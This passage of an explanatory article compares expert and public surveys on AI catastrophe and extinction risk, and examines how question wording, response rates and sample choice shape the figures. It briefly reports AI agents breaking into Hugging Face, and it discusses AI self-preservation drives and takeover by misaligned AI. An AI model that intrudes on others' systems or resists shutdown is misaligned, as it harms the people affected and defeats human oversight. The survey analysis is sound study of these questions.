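Chance alone would seldom produce even this difference between samples of this size. But the response rate fell between the two rounds, so a somewhat different mix of people may have replied. On the older question about five outcomes, the share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome had earlier fallen, from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. Together, the four rounds are better evidence that worry held steady than that it rose.

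The results came out in September 2026, in the same weeks as Jacob Coxon's resignation and the warnings that followed it, but the respondents had answered 21 months earlier, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The figures therefore don't measure how researchers reacted to the events of that summer.

### Why the mean is so much higher

Very high answers from a minority pulled up the mean. In the 2024 results, about a quarter of respondents probably account for most of the 18%. If the 49% who answered below 10% averaged 2%, and the 25% who answered between 10% and 25% averaged 12%, those two groups would contribute about 4 points to the mean. The remaining 26% would have to average about 55% to contribute the other 14 points.

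The mean estimate of the risk is 18%, but almost no AI researchers put it near that figure. About half put it below 10%, and a sizeable group put it several times higher than 18%. The mean is still useful to someone who wants to give every researcher's opinion equal weight, including the extreme ones.

### How the wording moved the answers

In 2023 AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the direct question.

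| What the respondent had to estimate | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The second row should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could end humanity. A terrorist could also use it to design a virus, for example. No respondent gave contradictory answers, since each saw only one version of the question. But the versions were assigned at random, so the wording is the likely cause of the difference. Naming a mechanism may make the outcome easier to imagine. Adding a deadline of 100 years lowered the mean by less than two points, so either the respondents expected most of the danger within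 a century or many of them paid little attention to the deadline.

The format of the answer made a bigger difference. When respondents divided 100 points among five outcomes, the mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, a little over half of the 16.2% they gave when asked directly about extinction or disempowerment. It was lower even though "extremely bad" covers more than those two outcomes and the question told respondents to assume that the machines exist. People seem to assign less probability to a catastrophe when they also have to divide points among four other outcomes. The difference doesn't appear in the medians, which are both 5%. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to common objections, Grace argues that the finding of at least 5% holds across all the wordings. That is true of the median, but the mean varies much more.

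Experts' forecasts of dates can vary widely with how the question is asked. In 2023 the combined forecast gave even odds that machines could do every task by 2047, while respondents asked about every occupation instead gave even odds by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. In the 2024 round they were still 56 years apart (2042 and 2098). The forecast for even odds of high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away when AI Impacts named a probability and asked for the year, but 34 years away when it named a year and asked for the probability.

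Grace lists this inconsistency first among the survey's weaknesses. Another weakness is that nobody knows how much of the 10% is for extinction itself. The question also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment," which could include a world in which everyone is alive and comfortable but machines make all the important decisions. Some respondents wrote in dangers other than extinction, and Grace suspects that the share for literal extinction is low. Headlines that report the result as "a 10% chance that AI kills everyone" therefore overstate it.

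Some critics suspect that people say 5% when they mean something tiny, because they are not used to thinking in small probabilities. Grace answers that someone whose real estimate was one in a million would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. She concedes that many of the 0% and 1% answers may stand for much smaller numbers. Correcting those would not change the median and would barely change the mean.

### The nine in ten who did not answer

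Such a low response rate leaves room for a large non-response bias. In the 2024 round, about a tenth of those invited replied, and 51% of those who answered the question gave a probability of at least 10%. If a share *x* of those who did not reply would also have given at least 10%, the share among everyone invited would be 5.1% + 0.9*x*, where 5.1% is the respondents' contribution.

| Non-respondents who would say at least 10% | All researchers who would say at least 10% | How many times likelier to reply those researchers were than the rest |
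|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 19 |
| 10% | 14% | 6.3 |
| 25% | 28% | 2.7 |
| 40% | 41% | 1.5 |
| 51% | 51% | 1 |
| 60% | 59% | 0.7 |

By arithmetic alone, the true share could be anything from 5% to 95%. The last column is more helpful because its ratios can be compared with the effects of other traits on who replied, which AI Impacts measured in 2023 by looking up details of people who had not answered. Women were 66% as likely to take part as the average invited author, authors with more than 1,000 citations 69% as likely, and people who had studied for a first degree in Asia 84% as likely. If opinions about extinction mattered about as much as these traits, the ratio would be around 1.5 in one direction or the other, and the true share would be between 40% and 60%. For the true share to be 14%, worried researchers would have to be six times as likely to reply as the others.

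AI Impacts' invitation described the survey's topic as "the future of AI progress". Announcing a survey about human extinction might well have influenced who responded, but extinction first came up on the third page of questions. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and 95% of those who started reached the end. If the subject had offended many researchers, more of them would probably have quit when they came to it.

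AI Impacts also asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% said "a great deal", so AI-safety enthusiasts can't have been a large part of the sample. Among those who had thought about it little or very little, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as among all respondents. These respondents are unlikely to have taken a 15-minute survey in order to spread alarm.

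This is good evidence that campaigners did not produce the 5% median of 2023, but it is weaker evidence against a subtler bias. A researcher who considers all talk about AI's future to be hype might delete an invitation about "the future of AI progress" without learning that the survey covers extinction, and would probably have given a low number. The data on experience show a hint of this kind of difference. Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect, which is true when seniority is measured by citations. But 48% of respondents with at least 20 years in their field gave 5% or more to an extremely bad outcome, against 58% of all respondents. If veterans also ignore surveys more often, the published figures are slightly too high. The lower response rate among people who had studied in Asia biases the figures in the other direction, because those who did reply gave higher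 medians for extinction.

The 2024 median of 10% is less robust than the earlier 5%. Only 51% of respondents answered 10% or more. If these researchers were about 5% more likely to reply than the others, the true share would be below half, and the true median would probably be 5%. The known biases could easily produce a difference that large. Readers can be fairly confident that a typical researcher at these venues gives a few per cent or more, but not that the typical answer is 10% rather than 5%.

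Grace suggests that a better test would be to pay a random group of researchers much more than $50 and see whether their answers differ. Asking people why they declined has not worked so far. The 2024 invitation included a link for giving a reason, and twelve people used it.

Other critics object to who runs the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* links AI Impacts to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with available resources and has increasingly focused on AI as an existential threat. Critics in the article also dislike the framing of the extinction question, and they argue that speculation about the distant future distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which paid for the survey, both support work on existential risk. Grace replies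 that money for such surveys is easy to find and that much of it goes to respondents to reduce bias. The concern remains, because people can share their funders' views without being pressured. But AI Impacts has published the questions and anonymised answers from 2023, so sceptics can check the analysis.

### What else worries researchers

Researchers who give extinction a 5% or 10% chance may still worry more about something else. University College London (UCL) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* covers 3,718 answers, which the UCL team sorted by hand. Malicious use came up in 10.6% of them, other misuse in 9.9%, misinformation in 8.8% and jobs in 7.1%. Existential risk came up in 3.4%, behind the public's poor understanding of AI (5.4%)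 and hype (5.1%). Another 4.0% mentioned alignment and control, and 1.0% a loss of human agency. At most 8.4% of answers mentioned at least one of these last three topics.

Karanam answers the question in the title with "Our survey suggests not", which goes too far. UCL asked people for their greatest worry, so a researcher who gave extinction a 10% chance and thought misinformation certain might reasonably have written "misinformation". UCL's survey would count that researcher as unconcerned about extinction, while AI Impacts' survey would put them in the more worried half. AI Impacts, which has an interest in the comparison but also publishes its own response rate, reports that UCL's was only 4%. The UCL result is good evidence that AI researchers are not preoccupied with extinction, but it is a poor guide to how probable they think extinction is.

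AI Impacts' own respondents ranked their concerns in much the same way. In 2023 it asked 1,345 of them how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information such as deepfakes came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion (79%) and dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73%). A powerful AI with badly set goals causing a catastrophe ranked lower, though more than 30% of respondents thought each of the eleven scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern.

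In 2023, 68% of the AI researchers surveyed thought that good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, while 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Of all respondents, 55% said that concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research to a large extent or almost entirely. Yet 70% wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research, up from 49% in 2016. A researcher can hold both views, thinking that the public worries about the wrong things and that the field neglects safety.

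### Whether researchers want to slow down

In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers what speed of AI progress over five years would make them most optimistic for humanity. Slower progress than at present was chosen by 35%, the current speed by 27% and faster progress by 38%. Tech Brew (2025) reported on what appears to be the UCL survey, in which four in ten researchers said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible and 29% said that it should. Researchers who reject "as quickly as possible" do not necessarily want a slowdown, because they may be happy with the current speed.

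A newer survey seems to show a shift towards caution. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on November 7 that more than half of the researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI systems. The source appears to be a survey by Cybernews, an online cybersecurity publication. Playtech's Romanian article on the Cybernews survey, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, says that 103 researchers answered online between October 1 and 9 and that almost 40% wanted development to slow. If both articles describe the same survey, the rest of the majority wanted development to stop.

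The Cybernews survey is weak evidence about AI researchers in general. Even if its 103 respondents had been drawn at random, the margin of error would be almost ten points, so a result slightly above half could easily occur even if most researchers opposed a slowdown. Respondents only had to have published or contributed to work on AI, including unreviewed preprints. Like the public polls that autumn, the survey also came soon after frightening news.

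Of the respondents, 22.3% (23 people) said that artificial general intelligence, meaning a system at least as good as a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual work, already exists, while 52.4% said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The idea that a self-improving system could become a major risk to humanity within five years seemed very plausible to 30.4% and somewhat plausible to 33.3%. But almost half of the respondents expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and 29% expected it to be bad. Many respondents evidently wanted to slow down as a precaution, not because they expected disaster.

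### How the choice of experts changes the figure

Different kinds of expert already gave different answers in a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. They surveyed attendees at two conferences, one on the philosophy and theory of AI and one on artificial general intelligence, as well as members of a Greek AI association and some of the most cited AI researchers. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, their paper on the survey, reports a median chance of 90% among attendees at the general intelligence conference, and 50% among the highly cited researchers, that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of reaching human level. The two conference groups also differed notably from the other two on whether the effect on humanity would be good or bad.

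People who work on catastrophic risk give much higher estimates than AI Impacts' respondents. Before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting of leaders in the field, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, and nine people said 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, which was the median among conference authors in 2023.

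The comparison is only approximate because the summit question did not mention AI, so a respondent could also count nuclear war or a natural pandemic. One attendee wrote that most of their estimate came from such indirect effects. Others put extinction itself below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely. Not every attendee was thinking mainly of rogue machines. When the organisers asked where the field should put more resources, 43 of the 59 wanted more for scenarios in which people use AI to seize power, while the group leaned slightly towards spending less on takeover by misaligned AI.

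Most of the gap between 10% and 25% is still likely due to who was surveyed, since safety specialists are partly self-selected. In AI Impacts' surveys, respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of advanced AI gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents, which could reflect self-selection, learning or both.

Employees of the leading AI companies are hard to place on this scale. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its sample under-represents them because these companies publish less and less at the conferences where it finds names. In 2026, SMARTmania reports, the non-profit Palisade Research published video interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at the first two, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said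 it was at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety teams are over-represented, so the interviews don't show how common such views are inside the companies.

Surveys of ordinary researchers have also produced different results. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the conferences AI Impacts used in 2016 and 2022. A fifth of them replied, and their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, according to Grace and colleagues. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports a median of 5% for both of its own rounds. In 2022 Michael and colleagues asked computational linguists, who study how computers process language, whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out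 nuclear war. Of the 327 who answered, 36% agreed. "Plausible" is as vague as "likely", so nobody can convert this figure into a probability.

NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts surveyed by the MIT AI Risk Initiative saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years, unless developers introduced more safeguards. AI Impacts' latest median is also 10%, but the two surveys covered very different outcomes. The MIT researchers defined catastrophic harm as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and a single severe hurricane can do that much financial damage. Someone who thought extinction impossible could still agree with the MIT figure if they thought a cyberattack might cause losses that large.

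## Studies that put the same questions to the public and to experts

Opinion polls and surveys of researchers measure different things, so comparing them can't show which group worries more about AI. Quinnipiac's 73% is the share of Americans who were concerned about human survival, while AI Impacts' 10% is the median researcher's estimate of a probability.

Differences in wording can make experts seem to contradict each other. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1%, even if AI advances rapidly. The two panels may not disagree, because financial losses alone could meet MIT's threshold for a catastrophe,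 while the institute's threshold required the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity.

A gap between public and expert opinion means little unless both groups answer the same question, with the same answer options, at about the same time. Even then, expertise may not have caused the gap, because experts also differ from the public in age, sex, education and income.

### Pew's paired surveys

The largest comparison of this kind is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In August 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults from a panel it recruits using randomly drawn home addresses. This is a probability sample, although only about 3% of the people first invited completed every stage from recruitment to this survey.

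To find experts, Pew Research Center listed everyone who had published or spoken at 21 conferences in 2023 and 2024. These included NeurIPS, meetings on ethics and fairness, and business events such as The AI Summit New York, so Pew's experts are a more varied group than AI Impacts' researchers. Pew included only people living in the United States, to make the expert and public samples easier to compare. It found email addresses for 7,933 people, and 1,013 of them completed the survey between August and October, a response rate of 12%. Three-quarters of the respondents were men, 40% were students and 21% worked for private companies. Pew didn't weight their answers, because nobody knows the make-up of the field, and it warns that the results represent only the experts who replied.

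| Answer | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US over 20 years will be positive | 17% | 56% |
| That impact will be negative | 35% | 15% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 24% | 76% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64% | 39% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans | 35% | 20% |
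| I want more control over how AI is used in my life | 55% | 57% |
| More worried that government will regulate too little than too much | 58% | 56% |

Experts were more than three times as likely as the public to expect a positive impact on the country, but most of the public did not expect a negative one. A third of adults thought good and bad effects would balance, and 16% weren't sure. Excluding those who weren't sure, 60% of experts and 20% of adults expected a positive impact, so the gap changes little.

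People who have built a career on AI will usually gain from its spread, whether or not it is good for others, so the 76% figure for personal benefit is weak evidence about what anyone else can expect.

The public was generally more pessimistic than experts about jobs, but not about every occupation. In both groups, 73% expected fewer jobs for cashiers, and about six in ten expected fewer for journalists. Experts were less likely than the public to expect job losses among teachers (31% against 43%), but far more likely to expect them among truck drivers (62% against 33%). The difference over truck drivers is probably because 51% of experts thought that AI already drove better than professional drivers, compared with 19% of the public.

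### Worries that both groups share

Majorities of both the public and the experts were extremely or very concerned about several harms that AI already causes. Inaccurate information from AI worried 66% of the public and 70% of experts, and biased decisions worried 55% of each group. A larger share of the public than of experts worried about AI being used to impersonate people (78% against 65%) and about the misuse of personal data (70% against about 60%), but these were also among the experts' main worries. The two groups differed most over job loss, which worried 56% of the public and 25% of experts, and over people losing connection with each other (57% against 37%).

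Experts were less concerned than the public about AI's effect on human connection, but they were almost as likely to expect harm to it. Pew found that 43% of experts and 47% of the public predicted a negative effect on personal relationships. Someone may be less concerned about a harm they expect because they care less about it or think it easier to live with.

Most of the public (62%) and most experts (53%) also had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Similar shares (59% and 55%) had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. Among experts, 60% of those at universities lacked confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those at private firms. Many university experts evidently expect good results from AI even though they don't trust the companies that make it.

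McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) write in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* that 21% of experts and 16% of the public were unsure whether the government would regulate too much or too little. Pew's tables of results show the reverse, with 16% of experts and 21% of the public unsure. This small mistake could mislead readers about which group is more undecided.

### Men and women among the experts

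Male experts were much more optimistic about AI than female experts. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected it to have a positive impact on the country, and 81% of men and 64% of women expected to benefit personally. The women were also far more worried about bias, data misuse and inaccurate information. Men in the general public were also more optimistic than women, but the gap was smaller, with 22% of men and 12% of women expecting a positive impact.

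Sex explains little of the gap between experts and the public. Men were 74% of the expert sample, but a simple calculation suggests that if half of the experts had been women, the share expecting a positive impact would have been about 50% instead of 56%. Women who work on AI were also more positive than men in the general public. Ethnicity doesn't account for the gap either. Half of the experts were Asian, and English-speaking Asian adults were the most optimistic ethnic group in the public sample, but only 31% of them expected a positive impact.

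Self-selection and the field's high pay are harder to rule out as explanations. Employees of private companies were only slightly more optimistic about AI's effect on the country than university staff (63% against 55%), which suggests that working for a company matters less than working in the field.

Pew collected all of these answers in 2024, nearly two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face and before the resignations and warnings of September 2026. The public's general unease had hardly changed by June 2026, but that does not show how the experts would answer now.

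### Probabilities for the same events

Pew's respondents chose between answers such as "very likely" and "somewhat likely", while the Forecasting Research Institute asks for numbers. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, began in the summer of 2025 and is to run for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The organisers selected these experts instead of writing to everyone on a list, so the panel depends less on who happens to answer an email and more on the organisers' judgement. Superforecasters and members of the public also take part. The sceptic Arvind Narayanan is a co-author of the paper, so the project isn't only the work of people who fear AI.

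Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the institute asked all three groups how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happened, was as likely as not to come by 2035. The causes they named most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, such as power grids.

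Here the experts were the more worried group, at least in that they expected trouble. But the threshold is low, since a single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people. Someone can be nearly certain that planes will crash in the next 25 years and still think that aviation does far more good than harm. The 62% therefore fits well with the optimism of Pew's experts and is poor evidence of a fear of extinction.

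The institute also asked about a global catastrophe directly caused by AI, which it defined as one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. It asked the panel to assume different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' medians were as follows.

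| Scenario | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute summarises this as a fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold.

Each row gives the risk of catastrophe if one scenario happens, so the overall risk also depends on how likely each scenario is. A reader who thought the rapid scenario had a one in four chance, and otherwise expected the slow one, would put the risk by 2100 at 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%. A journalist who cites this survey to report that "experts see a 10% chance of catastrophe" leaves out the most important condition, which is that the rapid scenario happens. The median in AI Impacts' survey was also 10%, but that survey asked about a different outcome and set no condition about speed.

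The panel also estimated the risk of catastrophes of this size from any cause. Under rapid AI progress, the median expert put it at 15% by 2100. The institute then calculated what share of each expert's total came from AI. The median share was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

The institute's written summary includes only the experts' medians for an AI catastrophe, not the spread of their individual estimates. A median of 10% could be consistent with a large group near zero and another above 50%. In their written reasons, the experts disagreed about whether a disaster would ever grow to this size, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. Superforecasters may also be further from the experts on this question than on the smaller event, because in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 they gave a catastrophe of the same size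 a much lower probability than AI experts did. The summary has no figure for the public either, so readers can't tell from it whether ordinary people fear a global catastrophe more than experts do.

### A smaller gap in optimism

A few weeks earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked a question similar to Pew's about AI's impact on the United States over the next 20 years. According to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public expected a positive impact. The expert figure is almost the same as Pew's 56%, but the public figure is 25 points higher than Pew's, so the gap between experts and the public is less than half as wide.

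Public opinion probably didn't become that much more favourable between 2024 and 2026, since other polls show no such change. The difference more likely comes from the sample, because people who keep answering long forecasting questionnaires may be more interested in technology than the average American. Experts were more optimistic than the public in both studies, but the gap is not necessarily as large as the 39 points Pew found.

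The panel also answered questions about how AI would affect people's abilities. About 73% of experts but only 49% of the public thought it would make people better at solving problems, and the gap was nearly as large for making difficult decisions. Similar shares of experts (68.4%) and the public (66.7%) expected it to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. The share was lowest among superforecasters, at 50.9%.

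### How accurate the panel has been

Some of a panel's short-term forecasts can be checked, unlike its forecasts for 2100. In April and May 2026 the institute asked about a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of software task that an AI model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The record at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already above the public's forecast for December and close to the experts'.

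In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute also concluded that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. If experts have underestimated how fast capabilities improve, they may also be underestimating the chance of the rapid scenario, in which they consider catastrophe five times as likely. But people's accuracy in forecasting benchmark results is only weak evidence of how well they can judge a more capable system's effect on human survival.

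Readers could easily misjudge the panel's record on another forecast. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The institute didn't count the suspension as such a restriction, because Anthropic had already released the models.

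The Forecasting Research Institute has also misreported the panel's views. A reader of its article *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that one question had asked panelists to predict a later judgement by others, rather than to say what they thought would happen. The institute revised the article and the report it was based on. A similar question from 2026 asks when most panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists, and press accounts could easily misreport it in the same way.

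### Practitioners in language technology

A smaller study found more pessimism in both groups. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, compared 212 members of the public with 76 practitioners (academics and industry staff who work on AI, mainly on systems that process language). They collected the answers in 2025 and published the study in November 2026. Of the public, 83% considered AI's present impact on society negative, compared with 46% of the practitioners. For its future impact, the figures were 77% and 51%.

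Loakman and Lin's sample wasn't representative, so we can't conclude that half of the people who build or study AI expect it to harm society, which would be a striking result. They recruited through university mailing lists, industry contacts, social media, Reddit and a website where people fill in each other's surveys. Most respondents were Europeans, and people with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to take part. Even a random sample of 76 would have a margin of error of about 11 points, so we can't conclude from the practitioners' figures of 46% and 51% that they are gloomier about the future than about the present.

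Loakman and Lin criticise Pew's study for its American focus and for bias among people who join survey panels. The first criticism is fair, but the second is odd because Pew drew its panel from random addresses, while Loakman and Lin recruited on Reddit.

The study's comparison between the two groups is more useful than its absolute numbers, because the groups came from similar places and had a similar mix of ages. The public was again more negative than the practitioners, and the questions covered subjects that Pew had left out. Among practitioners, 31% found it acceptable to train AI on copyrighted work without the owner's consent, compared with 4% of the public. Practitioners have an obvious interest in allowing this, since free data makes their work easier, but 64% of them opposed it. Three-quarters of the public, but only a third of practitioners, strongly rejected the idea that AI can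 be creative.

About 30% of the public sample worked in technology outside AI, and Loakman and Lin found no significant difference between them and the rest of the public sample. If technical knowledge made people optimistic, these respondents should have been closer to the practitioners. There were only about 60 of them, so the study could have missed a moderate difference, but the finding fits better with the idea that optimism comes from working in AI, or from whatever draws people into it.

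### Similar forecasts, different caution

For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences and 825 American adults in May 2024. They asked both groups the same questions about whether AI systems will ever have experiences, such as seeing, or feeling pleasure and pain. The two groups agreed about what will happen but disagreed about what to do.

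The median researcher gave a 25% chance that such a system would exist by 2034, and the median member of the public gave 30%. For 2100, the medians were 70% for researchers and 60% for the public. When Dreksler and colleagues combined all the answers about timing, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but researchers were less likely to think that such a system would never exist.

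The public and researchers differed sharply on policy. Two-thirds of the public wanted governments to immediately regulate AI that has experiences, compared with 41% of researchers. Forty-one percent of the public and 17% of researchers said developers should never choose to build it. The public was also more likely to think it would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without experiences (59% against 46%). Different views about when the technology will arrive can't explain why the public was more cautious. Researchers may see more benefits in it, trust developers more, or object to limits on their own field, but the survey doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

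### "The public is afraid, the experts are calm"

The common summary, that the public is more pessimistic about AI than experts are, is right about people's general attitude. Pew, the Forecasting Research Institute, and Loakman and Lin used different samples, and all found the public less optimistic than experts about AI's overall effect. The public was also more pessimistic about the total number of jobs, about personal harm, and, in Pew's survey, about major harm to humans.

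Half of the experts Pew surveyed took the possibility of major harm seriously, compared with two-thirds of the public. Among the experts, 20% called such harm extremely or very likely, and another 30% called it somewhat likely. Pew didn't define "major harm", so some respondents may have had extinction in mind and others a series of fatal medical errors.

The public and experts differ little on several questions. Both groups worry about false information and biased decisions, want more control over AI in their own lives and fear that regulation will be too weak. Among people who gave an opinion, about two-thirds of each group expected AI to harm elections. The shares of all respondents were further apart, at 61% of experts and 50% of the public, because 23% of the public and only 9% of experts weren't sure. The two groups were also nearly equal on news once the unsure are left out.

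On some questions, experts were more pessimistic than the public. Experts expected larger job losses for truck drivers and lawyers, and those on the institute's panel thought a deadly or very costly AI accident nearly twice as likely as the public did.

These studies don't test the summary as a claim about extinction, because none of them reports both groups' estimates of the chance that AI will end humanity. In some polls, many Americans call extinction likely, but no survey has asked experts the same question in the same words, and AI Impacts didn't put its question to the public.

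Experts can be both more hopeful and more alarmed than the public partly because they expect AI to matter more. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to rate AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among those who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average in the second survey was 8.06 and the public's was 7.25. Someone who expects AI to matter as much as electricity has more reason to predict both better medicine and worse accidents than someone who expects it to matter as much as credit cards.

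## Studies of why experts disagree

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, has put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe at 99%. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has put it below 1%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites both men and asks what could explain such different views.

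Researchers have tested two explanations for the disagreement about AI risk, and neither seems to account for much of it. One is that the sceptics don't know the arguments, and the other is that the two sides expect different developments over the next few years. People who had argued with each other for months still disagreed about how soon AI will gain real power, whether anyone can control its goals, how suddenly harm would come, and what to expect by default from an event with no precedent.

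### Familiarity with safety concepts

Severin Field emailed his survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. He asked how well they knew four concepts from ordinary machine learning and four from AI safety. The safety concepts were the alignment problem, scalable oversight (ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors), instrumental convergence and coherent extrapolated volition. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with quite different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.

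Forty-seven percent of the respondents knew the alignment problem well or fairly well, but only 21% knew instrumental convergence that well, and 63% had only heard of it or had never heard of it. Field's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" the concept.

Respondents also rated nine statements, which Field based on objections that AI experts had raised in earlier interviews. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least one in five agreed with both. The answers formed two clusters. People who thought that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we could always turn them off and that the risks are overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

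The better respondents said they knew instrumental convergence, the less they agreed that the risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23. Familiarity therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers, which is too little to support Field's conclusion that unfamiliarity and lack of concern are "strongly correlated". Another of his comparisons shows a larger difference but rests on a small group. Only about 25 people were familiar with scalable oversight, and about four of them (15%) agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

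Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. His data fit the reverse explanation just as well, that people's views affect whether they read the literature. Someone who already fears advanced AI has a reason to read about it and will pick up the vocabulary, while someone who finds the idea silly probably won't.

The sample makes this hard to rule out, because most of its safety researchers came from the fellowship that funded the study, and people apply for such a fellowship because they are already worried about the danger. Probably only seven safety researchers rated the statements, since their average ratings (1.57, 1.86, 4.71 and so on) are all multiples of one-seventh. On whether the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 among academics. A handful of people who are both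 unusually worried and unusually well read could produce much of a correlation this weak.

Half of the respondents (51%) agreed that self-preservation drives would emerge in advanced AI. This is the main claim of instrumental convergence, though most of them didn't know the term.

If people are unworried about AI because they don't know the arguments for its risks, reading those arguments should worry them more. Field tested this by giving each respondent one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, didn't mention extinction and served as a baseline. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading.

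Participants' worry rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance, and no passage clearly worked better than the others. Field thinks this shows how robust the two worldviews are. But only 87 people continued past the readings, or about 22 per passage, so he could easily have missed a moderate effect. Five minutes of reading is also little time to learn about the subject.

### Four months of argument

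From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Participants deliberated in four stages, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts, according to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

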